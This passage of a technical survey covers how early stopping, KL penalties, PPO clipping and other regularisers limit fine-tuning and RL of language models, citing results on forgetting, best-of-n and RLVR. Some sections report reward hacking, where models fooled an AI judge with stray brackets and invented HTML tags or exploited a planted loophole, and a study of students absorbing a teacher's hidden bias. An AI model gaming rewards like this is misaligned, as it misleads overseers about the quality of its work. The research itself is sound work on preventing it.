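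That result shows only that early stopping is not much worse than ridge, but it can also be much better. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that the excess error of gradient descent with comparable regularisation is always at most a constant factor times ridge's. On some problems, even optimally tuned ridge is worse than gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. In the table, at a curvature of 1, 100 steps close the gap almost completely, while the matching penalty leaves 9% of it open. A penalty strong enough to limit movement in the noisy flat directions also limits movement in the steep ones, which early stopping largely avoids.

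Language models train on a logarithmic loss, so logistic regression is a closer analogue than least-squares regression. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the logarithmic loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Early stopping therefore can't be measured as a fraction of the distance to an optimum. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this case with noisy labels and more weights than examples in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, whereas without stopping, the logarithmic loss on new examples grows without limit.

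They also compared the stopped and penalised weights for smooth convex losses in general (a convex loss has a single valley). When training starts from zero, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. This is a much looser match than in linear regression. In the worst case for logistic regression, the distance between the two vectors can grow without bound.

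None of these results concerns a pretrained network. In a linear model this makes little difference, because we can subtract the pretrained model's predictions from the data and treat the change in weights as a new set of weights starting at zero. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, extended the argument to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They showed that a wide enough transformer is nearly linear around its pretrained weights:

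fine-tuned output ≈ pretrained output + (change in weights) · (gradient of the pretrained output).

In Sun and Raskutti's theory, fine-tuning amounts to regression on the pretrained model's errors, and stopping early amounts to a penalty on the change in weights. The closer the pretrained model is to the target, the sooner training should stop. They offer this as an explanation of why two to five passes through the data usually suffice.

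Their equation for the matching penalty sets λ equal to the learning rate times the stopping time. Read literally, this would make longer training equivalent to a stronger penalty. The derivation above and the results of Ali and colleagues both require λ to be the reciprocal of that product.

The larger difficulty is that the proof assumes near-linearity, relying on networks so wide that even pretraining left the weights close to their random starting values. Sun and Raskutti also tested GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that a property of the pretrained network's gradients correctly ranked three classification tasks by how well the model learned them. But they could not compute the theoretical stopping time in practice, so they stopped training when the error on held-out examples stopped improving. The experiments therefore support the theory's predictions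 about which tasks are easy to learn but do not directly test its account of stopping.

### Where the match breaks down

A large learning rate breaks the match even for a quadratic loss. At η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the gap between the weights and the optimum by −0.5, so the weights overshoot the optimum and approach it from alternate sides. Above a curvature of 20, each step moves them farther from it. At 25, the gap is 58 times its original size after ten steps, so even a small number of steps can move the weights far.

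Adam breaks the match with an L2 penalty in a different way. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. This removes much of the preference for steep directions, and so much of the protection for flat ones. Rescaling each weight's gradient separately can also move the model along directions in which plain gradient descent would not have moved it at all. For a typical fine-tuning run, the limit of ηT per weight is therefore better supported than the comparison with an L2 penalty.

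In networks that learn new features during training, curvature changes along the way and the path through weight space bends. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the consequences in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* with a two-weight model that predicts θ₁θ₂x. If the single training example is x = 1, y = 1, any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits it perfectly. Starting from (1, 0), gradient flow ends at about (1.27, 0.79). An L2 penalty on distance from the start, however weak, leads instead to the nearest perfect fit, (1.38, 0.72). Both points give the same predictions in this small model, but in a large network, two perfect fits to the training data can give very different answers to new inputs.

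Whittle and colleagues propose penalising the square of the path's length instead of the straight-line distance. Under exact gradient flow, this is equivalent to early stopping because the penalty leaves the path unchanged and only determines how far along it training goes. The bound of √(t × fall in loss) is also a bound on the path's length. For networks of this kind, early stopping therefore limits how far the weights travel, and it limits their final distance from the start only because that distance can't exceed the length of the path.

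Other networks replace the L2 penalty with a different one altogether. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. Most of the true coefficients are zero, and pretraining has already made some coefficients nonzero, not always the right ones. When the two weights in each pair start out nearly balanced, training without any explicit penalty behaves as if the following charges applied:

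| Coefficient after pretraining | Charge for a final value c |
|---|---|
| Zero | \|c\| |
| Nonzero, and c has the same sign | 0 |
| Nonzero, and c has the opposite sign | 2\|c\| |

Raising an inherited coefficient from 0.5 to 5 incurs no penalty here, while an L2 penalty would penalize it heavily. The network tends to keep the pretrained coefficients in use and preserve their signs, but it does little to preserve their sizes. This helps if pretraining selected the right coefficients, because fine-tuning then needs far fewer examples to find the rest.

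If pretraining made a coefficient nonzero when it should be zero, the error can persist, because the implicit penalty does not push inherited coefficients back to zero. Declèves and colleagues proved that a suitably stopped run finds every true coefficient before it adds any new false one, but false ones present at the start may remain, and in general more data does not guarantee their removal. Their influence can still fade, since the bound on the total error shrinks as the sample grows. A standard explicit penalty that still applies to inherited coefficients, but less strongly than to others, does remove the false ones.

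Stopping time still sets the strength of a penalty in this kind of network. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) compared early-stopped runs of a similar network with explicitly penalised solutions that had the same training error. The two had similar errors in the recovered coefficients, and later stopping times corresponded to weaker penalties. The penalty itself depended on how the network was initialised, so the step count alone does not determine what a run will preserve.

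### Penalties towards zero and towards the pretrained weights

Developers can also add an explicit weight penalty, whose effect depends on the value it pulls the weights towards. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which for a pretrained model means away from what it has learned. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01, a pretrained value of 1 and an optimum of 2, a penalty on distance from the pretrained value leads to 1.09 at λ = 0.1, while weight decay leads to 0.18. Where the curvature is zero, the distance penalty leaves the pretrained value at 1, while weight decay eventually shrinks it to zero.

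In a short run, though, weight decay has little effect. It usually shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, so 1,000 steps with η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1 remove only 0.1% of a weight. The damage becomes serious in long runs or at high learning rates.

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared ordinary weight decay with a penalty towards the starting point, called L2-SP, on image-recognition networks. L2-SP was much more effective, and it helped even in runs that also stopped early. This suggests that early stopping and L2-SP are not fully interchangeable, perhaps because they restrict movement in different directions to different degrees. Early stopping doesn't need the stored copy of the pretrained weights that L2-SP requires, and it also saves computation.

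A penalty towards the pretrained weights can also strengthen an unwanted change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on text from a teacher model with a hidden bias, such as a fondness for cats. In subliminal learning, the student picks up the bias even though the text does not mention it. Training changed only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights whose rank determines how many different changes it can make. With 10,000 examples, students with adapters of rank 128 or 256 barely acquired the bias. When a penalty pulled the adapter towards zero, and so the student towards its original weights, these students acquired the bias about as strongly as an unpenalised student of rank 8, or more strongly.

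The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty, so the result shows only that some penalties have this effect. The effect may arise because a distance penalty favours whichever change lowers the loss most for a given movement of the weights. Adopting the teacher's bias could take one small shift that slightly improves the fit to every example, whereas memorising the examples one by one would take many changes.

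## Does limiting weight updates keep behaviour close to the base model?

A small change in the weights usually causes a small change in behaviour, but how small depends on the direction in which the weights move. Two weight changes of the same length can cause KL divergences that differ by a factor of ten thousand. Capping the number of steps or the learning rate therefore only loosely limits how far behaviour moves from the base model.

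### From weight distance to KL divergence

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by a small vector δ, and this changes the log-probability of each response y by a small amount u(y). The new probabilities are π₀(y)e^u(y), so the KL divergence from the base policy is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) e^u(y) u(y) ≈ Σ π₀(y) [u(y) + u(y)²].

The new probabilities must still add up to 1, which forces Σ π₀(y) u(y) to be about −½ Σ π₀(y) u(y)². Substituting this leaves

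KL(π‖π₀) ≈ ½ Σ π₀(y) u(y)².

For a small enough step, u(y) = s(y)·δ, where s(y) is the gradient of ln π₀(y) with respect to the weights. The divergence is then

KL(π‖π₀) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ π₀(y) s(y) s(y)ᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight and measures how strongly the model's probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. With many prompts, F is the average of the matrices for each prompt. Swapping the two policies gives the same approximation, so KL is approximately symmetric for small changes.

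Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and chooses between responses A and B. On the training prompt, the log-odds of B are 10w₁ + 0.1w₂, so the base model picks each response half the time. Raising w₁ by 0.1 increases the probability of B to 73%, a divergence of 0.111 nats (the approximation gives 0.125). Raising w₂ by 0.1 instead gives a divergence of 0.0000125 nats. Raising w₁ by 0.001 while lowering w₂ by 0.1 changes nothing on this prompt.

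The two weights might swap roles on a prompt that never appears in training. Raising w₂ by 0.1 would then change behaviour on that prompt by 0.111 nats, while the divergence on the training prompt would still be only 0.0000125. A KL penalty computed on training prompts would barely increase. A limit on weight movement applies to both directions equally, so it gives some protection on prompts that nobody thought to include, but it also restricts harmless changes.

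We can turn a weight limit into a KL limit using the largest eigenvalue of F, which measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. The divergence is at most half that eigenvalue times the squared distance. In the example the eigenvalue is about 25, so a distance of 0.1 allows at most 0.125 nats. F changes as the weights move, so this conversion holds only near the base model. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small weight change, because weights can move far in insensitive directions while the divergence stays small.

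### Limits on each update

Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from the latest policy's responses, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the version that produced them. Many algorithms therefore limit each update to a trust region, usually by setting a maximum KL divergence between the latest policy and the next one. Under the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, the best step within that limit points along F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix and g is the gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying by F⁻¹ shortens the step in directions that strongly affect the policy's outputs and lengthens it in directions that have little effect.

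Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a cheaper device called clipping. For each token it maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A].

Here ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy as it was before this round of updates, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If A is positive, raising ρ above 1 + ε doesn't increase the objective any further, and if A is negative, neither does lowering ρ below 1 − ε. But ρ can still go past these limits, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

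Each round limits change relative to the policy from the previous round, so the permitted changes compound. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so it can rise from one in a million to one half in 72 rounds. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues had about 1,950 rounds.

Small updates in the same direction produce more KL divergence together than the sum of their separate divergences. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the base model, so a hundred rounds of 0.00001 nats each come to about 0.1 nats if they all go in the same direction, but only near 0.001 if they go in random directions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained GPT-3 models using PPO with no KL penalty. The divergence from the base policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as we would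 expect if the weights kept moving in much the same direction. They note that PPO's limit on each update slows this growth considerably, but it does not cap the total.

A KL penalty has the same weakness if developers keep moving its reference point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that *i* rounds with coefficient β, each measured from the previous round's policy, have the same optimum as a single penalty of β/*i* measured from the base. In the earlier example of three responses, four rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same result as a single penalty with β = 0.25, and the rare response C reaches a probability of 96%.

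### Combining the two anchors

Standard PPO for language models measures distance from two policies at once, with a KL penalty towards the base and clipping around the latest policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this confines each update to the overlap between the two regions, which becomes more restrictive as training moves away from the base. They replace the arrangement with two KL penalties that share one coefficient:

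expected advantage − β [μ KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − μ) KL(π‖π_t)],

where π_t is the latest policy and μ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the penalty that goes to the base. This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^μ π_t^(1−μ).

If every round reached its exact optimum for a fixed reward, the policy would settle at the exponential tilt of the base with coefficient μβ. The penalty towards the base determines this endpoint, while the penalty towards the latest policy affects how fast training reaches it. With μ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the coefficient is only 0.005. With μ = 0, the policy's total distance from the base has no limit.

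He and colleagues tested their method on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, starting from Qwen2-7B. One language model supplied the rewards and another judged the results. Averaged over the three tasks, the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the base model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for PPO and 85.2% for GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt and compares each with the group's average. On harmlessness, the new method and GRPO scored almost the same. When He and colleagues set μ to 0, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended, which they count as reward hacking.

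They also report higher reward at lower KL than the other methods. But they measured their own method's KL from the blended reference, which moves with the policy, so the comparison doesn't show that the model stayed closer to the base model.

### Step size and lost abilities

Supervised fine-tuning often runs with no KL penalty at all, so the learning rate and the number of steps do most of the limiting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, varied the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples per step, while keeping each run at two passes through the data. A larger batch means fewer steps. The last column below compares the nominal update budget, ηT, with that of the gentler run on the same task:

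| Model and new task | η | Batch size | Gain on new task (points) | Change in other abilities (points) | Relative ηT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 | 0.63 |

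In the Llama runs, the model with the smaller nominal budget (ηT) lost 33 points on its other abilities, which included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The model with the larger budget lost nothing, so ηT is a poor guide to side effects. Noisy updates from small batches partly cancel, so the larger-budget model's weights may have moved less than its budget suggests.

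Joshi and colleagues also measured directly how far the weights had moved, using three different norms in both absolute and relative terms, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot a great deal and runs that did not. This is unsurprising given the Fisher approximation, because a norm does not account for which directions affect behaviour. They add that stopping training earlier would not have solved the problem, because severe forgetting began early in the run.

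Lowering the learning rate to preserve other abilities can reduce gains on the target task. Training Qwen2.5-7B on bar-exam questions, with the settings that gave the best overall balance, raised its exam score by 23 points but lowered its scores on other tests by about 10 points on average. Accuracy fell from 77% to 65% on a test of refusing harmful prompts, and from 22% to 11% on a jailbreak test. Limiting the average drop to two points reduced the exam gain to 7 points.

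Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the effect of step size. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on dialogue and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher learning rates damaged general abilities more and rotated the model's internal representations further from those of the base model. When they moved one of the models along individual updates, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell more and more slowly. Reaching a given loss with large steps therefore takes more total rotation. Most of the rotation happened near the start of training, which fits the early forgetting that Joshi and colleagues saw.

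In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models trained on English and then on Spanish forgot less English at lower learning rates, but each further reduction helped less, and training took more steps. Mixing in replay data, which acts as a KL penalty towards the old behaviour, allowed a high learning rate without as much forgetting.

### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven algorithms and found that training changed 5% to 30% of the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range, and reports that supervised fine-tuning changed about 85% to 95%.

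Rounding may account for some of the difference. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. Near a value of 0.02, neighbouring numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical update under Adam is about sixty times too small to change the stored weight. Training code often keeps a 32-bit copy in which such updates can accumulate, but a comparison of 16-bit checkpoints would still count many slightly altered weights as unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning often uses higher learning rates (ten times higher in one of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons), so rounding would erase fewer of its changes.

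Mukherjee and colleagues regard the sparsity as intrinsic to RL. They found that the sets of weights changed in runs with different random seeds, datasets and algorithms overlapped much more than chance would produce. Rounding could also produce some overlap, because the gaps between representable numbers are wider for large weights, and the same weights are large in every run. Repeating the measurements with 32-bit weights throughout would help separate the two explanations.

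A sparse update can still be large. Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to almost every weight matrix were nearly full-rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

### Changes that accompany reward hacking

The shape of the reward around the policy might separate good changes from bad ones, even if neither distance nor the number of altered weights does. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model is probably wrong where its score changes sharply between similar responses, since their true quality seldom differs so much. Their gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the expected proxy reward. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. They estimate the extra term using the difference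 between the gradient at the current weights and the gradient a short way along it.

They compared the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models, tuning the strength of each. In the instruction-following test, a language model compared responses with reference answers. The other tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards either from fixed rules or from a small language model acting as judge:

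| Test | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 3B model (win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rules, 1.5B model (accuracy) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B model (accuracy) | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B model (accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as this reward hacking began. The method's advantage over a KL penalty is largest with the weak judge, which was the most exploitable. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, but text is made of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a wrong answer if it lies in a flat region.

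They also found that moving the KL reference to the current policy at intervals raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62% to 78%. In theory this only weakens the penalty, but no fixed penalty coefficient (β) did as well. So the path training takes can affect the result even when two methods have the same optimum.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of movement instead. They first train briefly on clean, supervised examples and extract the few directions that dominate the resulting change in each weight matrix. During RL they project every gradient onto those directions and discard the rest. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a planted loophole, and measured true reward with the loophole removed:

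| Method | True reward after 1 pass | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary RL was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. Its main direction of movement also turned further between steps 20 and 80 than in a clean run. Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse here, so its success against a weak judge does not carry over to every kind of loophole.

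Every run in this preliminary workshop study used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. At that strength, a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough to offset million-to-one odds against a behaviour under the base policy, so the collapse of ordinary RL is weak evidence about what a stronger penalty would have done. Deng and colleagues also did not include an ordinary run at a lower learning rate. Projection removes much of each gradient, so some of the delay may come from slower training. The method also depends on clean examples of the intended task, which provide information about the right direction that neither a step limit nor the base policy contains.

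## How much improvement can a given budget reach?

If the rewards of the base model's responses follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy whose KL divergence from the base model is at most K nats can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). A budget of two nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four standard deviations requires at least eight nats.

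### The square-root bound

Let μ be the base policy's mean reward on a prompt. The proof assumes that, for every t > 0,

Σ π₀(y) exp(t[r(y) − μ]) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. A Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ gives equality. With other sub-Gaussian rewards, very high scores are about as rare as with a Gaussian, or rarer.

The proof also uses the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

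Σ π(y) f(y) ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln Σ π₀(y) exp(f(y)).

This follows from the earlier identity J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β) by setting β = 1, using f as the reward, and dropping the last term, which is never positive.

Now take f = t(r − μ). The left side becomes t times the gain in average reward. For a policy within K nats, the right side is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

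*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound from this inequality, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a version of the short proof above. For an exactly Gaussian reward, the exponential tilt reaches the bound, raising the mean by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. As Mroueh points out, a better algorithm therefore cannot raise the bound. Raising it requires a different base policy whose responses vary more in reward or include more very high scores.

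Returns diminish as the budget grows. For a Gaussian reward, a little more divergence beyond K nats adds at most σ/√(2K) of reward per nat, which is 0.71σ when K is 1 and 0.22σ when K is 10.

Here σ is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. If some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the model writes, that variation doesn't increase the possible gain. When σ is the same for every prompt, the bound also holds for a budget averaged over prompts, because spreading the divergence unevenly reduces the possible gain.

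### Which rewards the bound covers

The bound holds for any reward, as long as σ describes that reward's own spread under the base policy, so it limits the gain in intended reward as well as in proxy reward. If the lower tail is also Gaussian-like, there is a matching limit on how far the intended reward can fall. A policy 2 nats from the base model could then be anywhere from two standard deviations worse to two better by the intended measure. Developers can rarely measure the intended reward's spread, so they usually can't calculate these limits.

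Aouad and colleagues apply the bound directly to the intended reward in a simplified model. They treat each response's intended reward as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution and assume that the base policy picks responses without regard to reward. The second assumption is only an approximation, because a real base model already favours good answers to some extent. Their full result adds a second ceiling, set by the amount of preference data.

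With somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh shows that the bound becomes

gain ≤ σ√(2K) + cK,

where c grows with the weight of the tail. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, a budget of 8 nats allows a gain of 8 instead of 4. If the upper tail is so heavy that exp(tr) has an infinite mean for every positive t, the argument gives no limit at all.

Rewards between 0 and 1 have σ of at most 1/2, so the gain is at most √(K/2). This bound is very loose when successes are rare. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the bound allows a success rate of up to 71% with a KL budget of 1 nat, while the exact calculation for a single behaviour gives 9.5%.

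### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling offers a way to see how close a simple method comes to the bound. Rank each response by u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

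KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is in general only an upper bound, although Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had used it as if it were exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. For any n, the most best-of-n can do is always give the better response, and that policy has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

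The formula fails there because the same response appears repeatedly among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the error is below 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied responses but can be badly wrong for multiple-choice answers. Mroueh proved that the formula is exact when every response has a different reward and the rewards vary continuously, and that it remains an upper bound under weaker conditions that allow ties.

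For Gaussian rewards, the gains are:

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain from best-of-n | Largest gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86σ | 5.06σ |

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses achieves about 94% of the largest gain possible within a KL budget of 5.9 nats. Choosing from a million responses instead increases the gain by only 50%.

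### Finding a rare solution

Making a one-in-a-million solution reliable takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, so a small KL budget rules it out. Even without a KL limit, the model must first produce the solution during training, because on-policy training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. A run that draws 8 responses per problem and makes 20 passes through its problems samples each problem 160 times. The chance that those samples include a one-in-a-million solution is about 1 in 6,000, unless training on other problems makes that solution more likely.

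Finding a solution during training and having enough KL budget to learn it are separate obstacles. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time, so it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the same steps, it can raise each step's success rate to 90%, and the model will then complete the solution 35% of the time without having seen it during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL reaches previously inaccessible solutions in this way. However, learning the steps on easier problems does not reduce the KL divergence required. Making all ten steps certain takes 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats, the same as making the whole solution certain directly.

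### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers with an automatic check, teaches models to solve new problems. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

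Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 steps, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% after 150 steps, 66.6% after 300 and 63.9% after 450.

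They found similar patterns in other models and in programming and visual problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts. A model trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the range of problems the base model solved. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model solved.

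Others have since run similar comparisons, including Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, *What Broke & Why* (2026), and Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*:

| Source | Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 28.3% | k = 256: 69.1% → 63.9% |
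| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | k = 256: 96.2% → 93.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | k = 256: 53.3% → 46.7% |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | k = 64: 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | k = 256: 94.5% → 96.9% |

Bangera and Gupta favour the sharpening explanation, although pass@256 rose in their run. They trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and the classifiers worked about equally well at every stage of training. Training apparently did not make the model's internal representation of errors any clearer.

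Pass@k can fall overall even when some problems become newly solvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, the model lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. Chen and colleagues likewise found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds on one of 8 attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it makes the model's output less varied. On average over two harder benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early stopping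 therefore preserved breadth with almost no loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On AIME 2025, this raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. The experiment is good evidence that RLVR does not have to narrow a model's abilities, but weaker evidence that it greatly extends them.

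Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be capable of solving it. If its chance of success is 1 in 1,000, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 takes only 0.37 nats of KL divergence and makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. This modest change in divergence therefore looks like a new ability on a pass@k chart.

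The Omni-MATH results also suggest that something other than divergence limited these models, because a much more accurate policy exists within a moderate KL budget and training did not find it. With a perfect answer checker, choosing the best of 256 responses from the base model would be right 69.1% of the time, and the resulting policy would be at most 4.55 nats from the base. RLVR reached 28.3% on the test problems and only 42.5% on the problems it trained on. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all of them fell more than 40 points short of the best-of-256 accuracy on the test problems.

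Training on solutions from another source can help. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k (the number of attempts per problem) they tested.

### Does a KL penalty hinder exploration?

A KL penalty can keep a rare solution rare even after training has found it. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A solution that starts with a probability of one in a million ends at 99.8% with β = 0.05, 2.2% with β = 0.1 and 0.015% with β = 0.2.

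The penalty may also make the solution harder to find. The model incurs the penalty every time it uses an unfamiliar approach, but receives no reward until that approach produces a correct answer. Training can therefore pull the model back towards familiar approaches before the new one has succeeded.

The evidence for this second effect is limited. The Omni-MATH runs and those of Chen and colleagues had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot have caused their loss of breadth. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. A penalty that small is far too weak to outweigh the reward for learning any plausible solution. The penalty might have affected the course of training, or the difference could be chance, since this was only one comparison.

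A fixed β would produce a plateau even in a run that explored perfectly, so the early plateau in Ma and colleagues' KL-penalised runs does not by itself show that the penalty had stopped exploration, as they interpret it. Their alternative to the penalty scored about 31% higher on average than the RL algorithm DAPO across four programming tests, but DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty either.

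### Moving the reference policy

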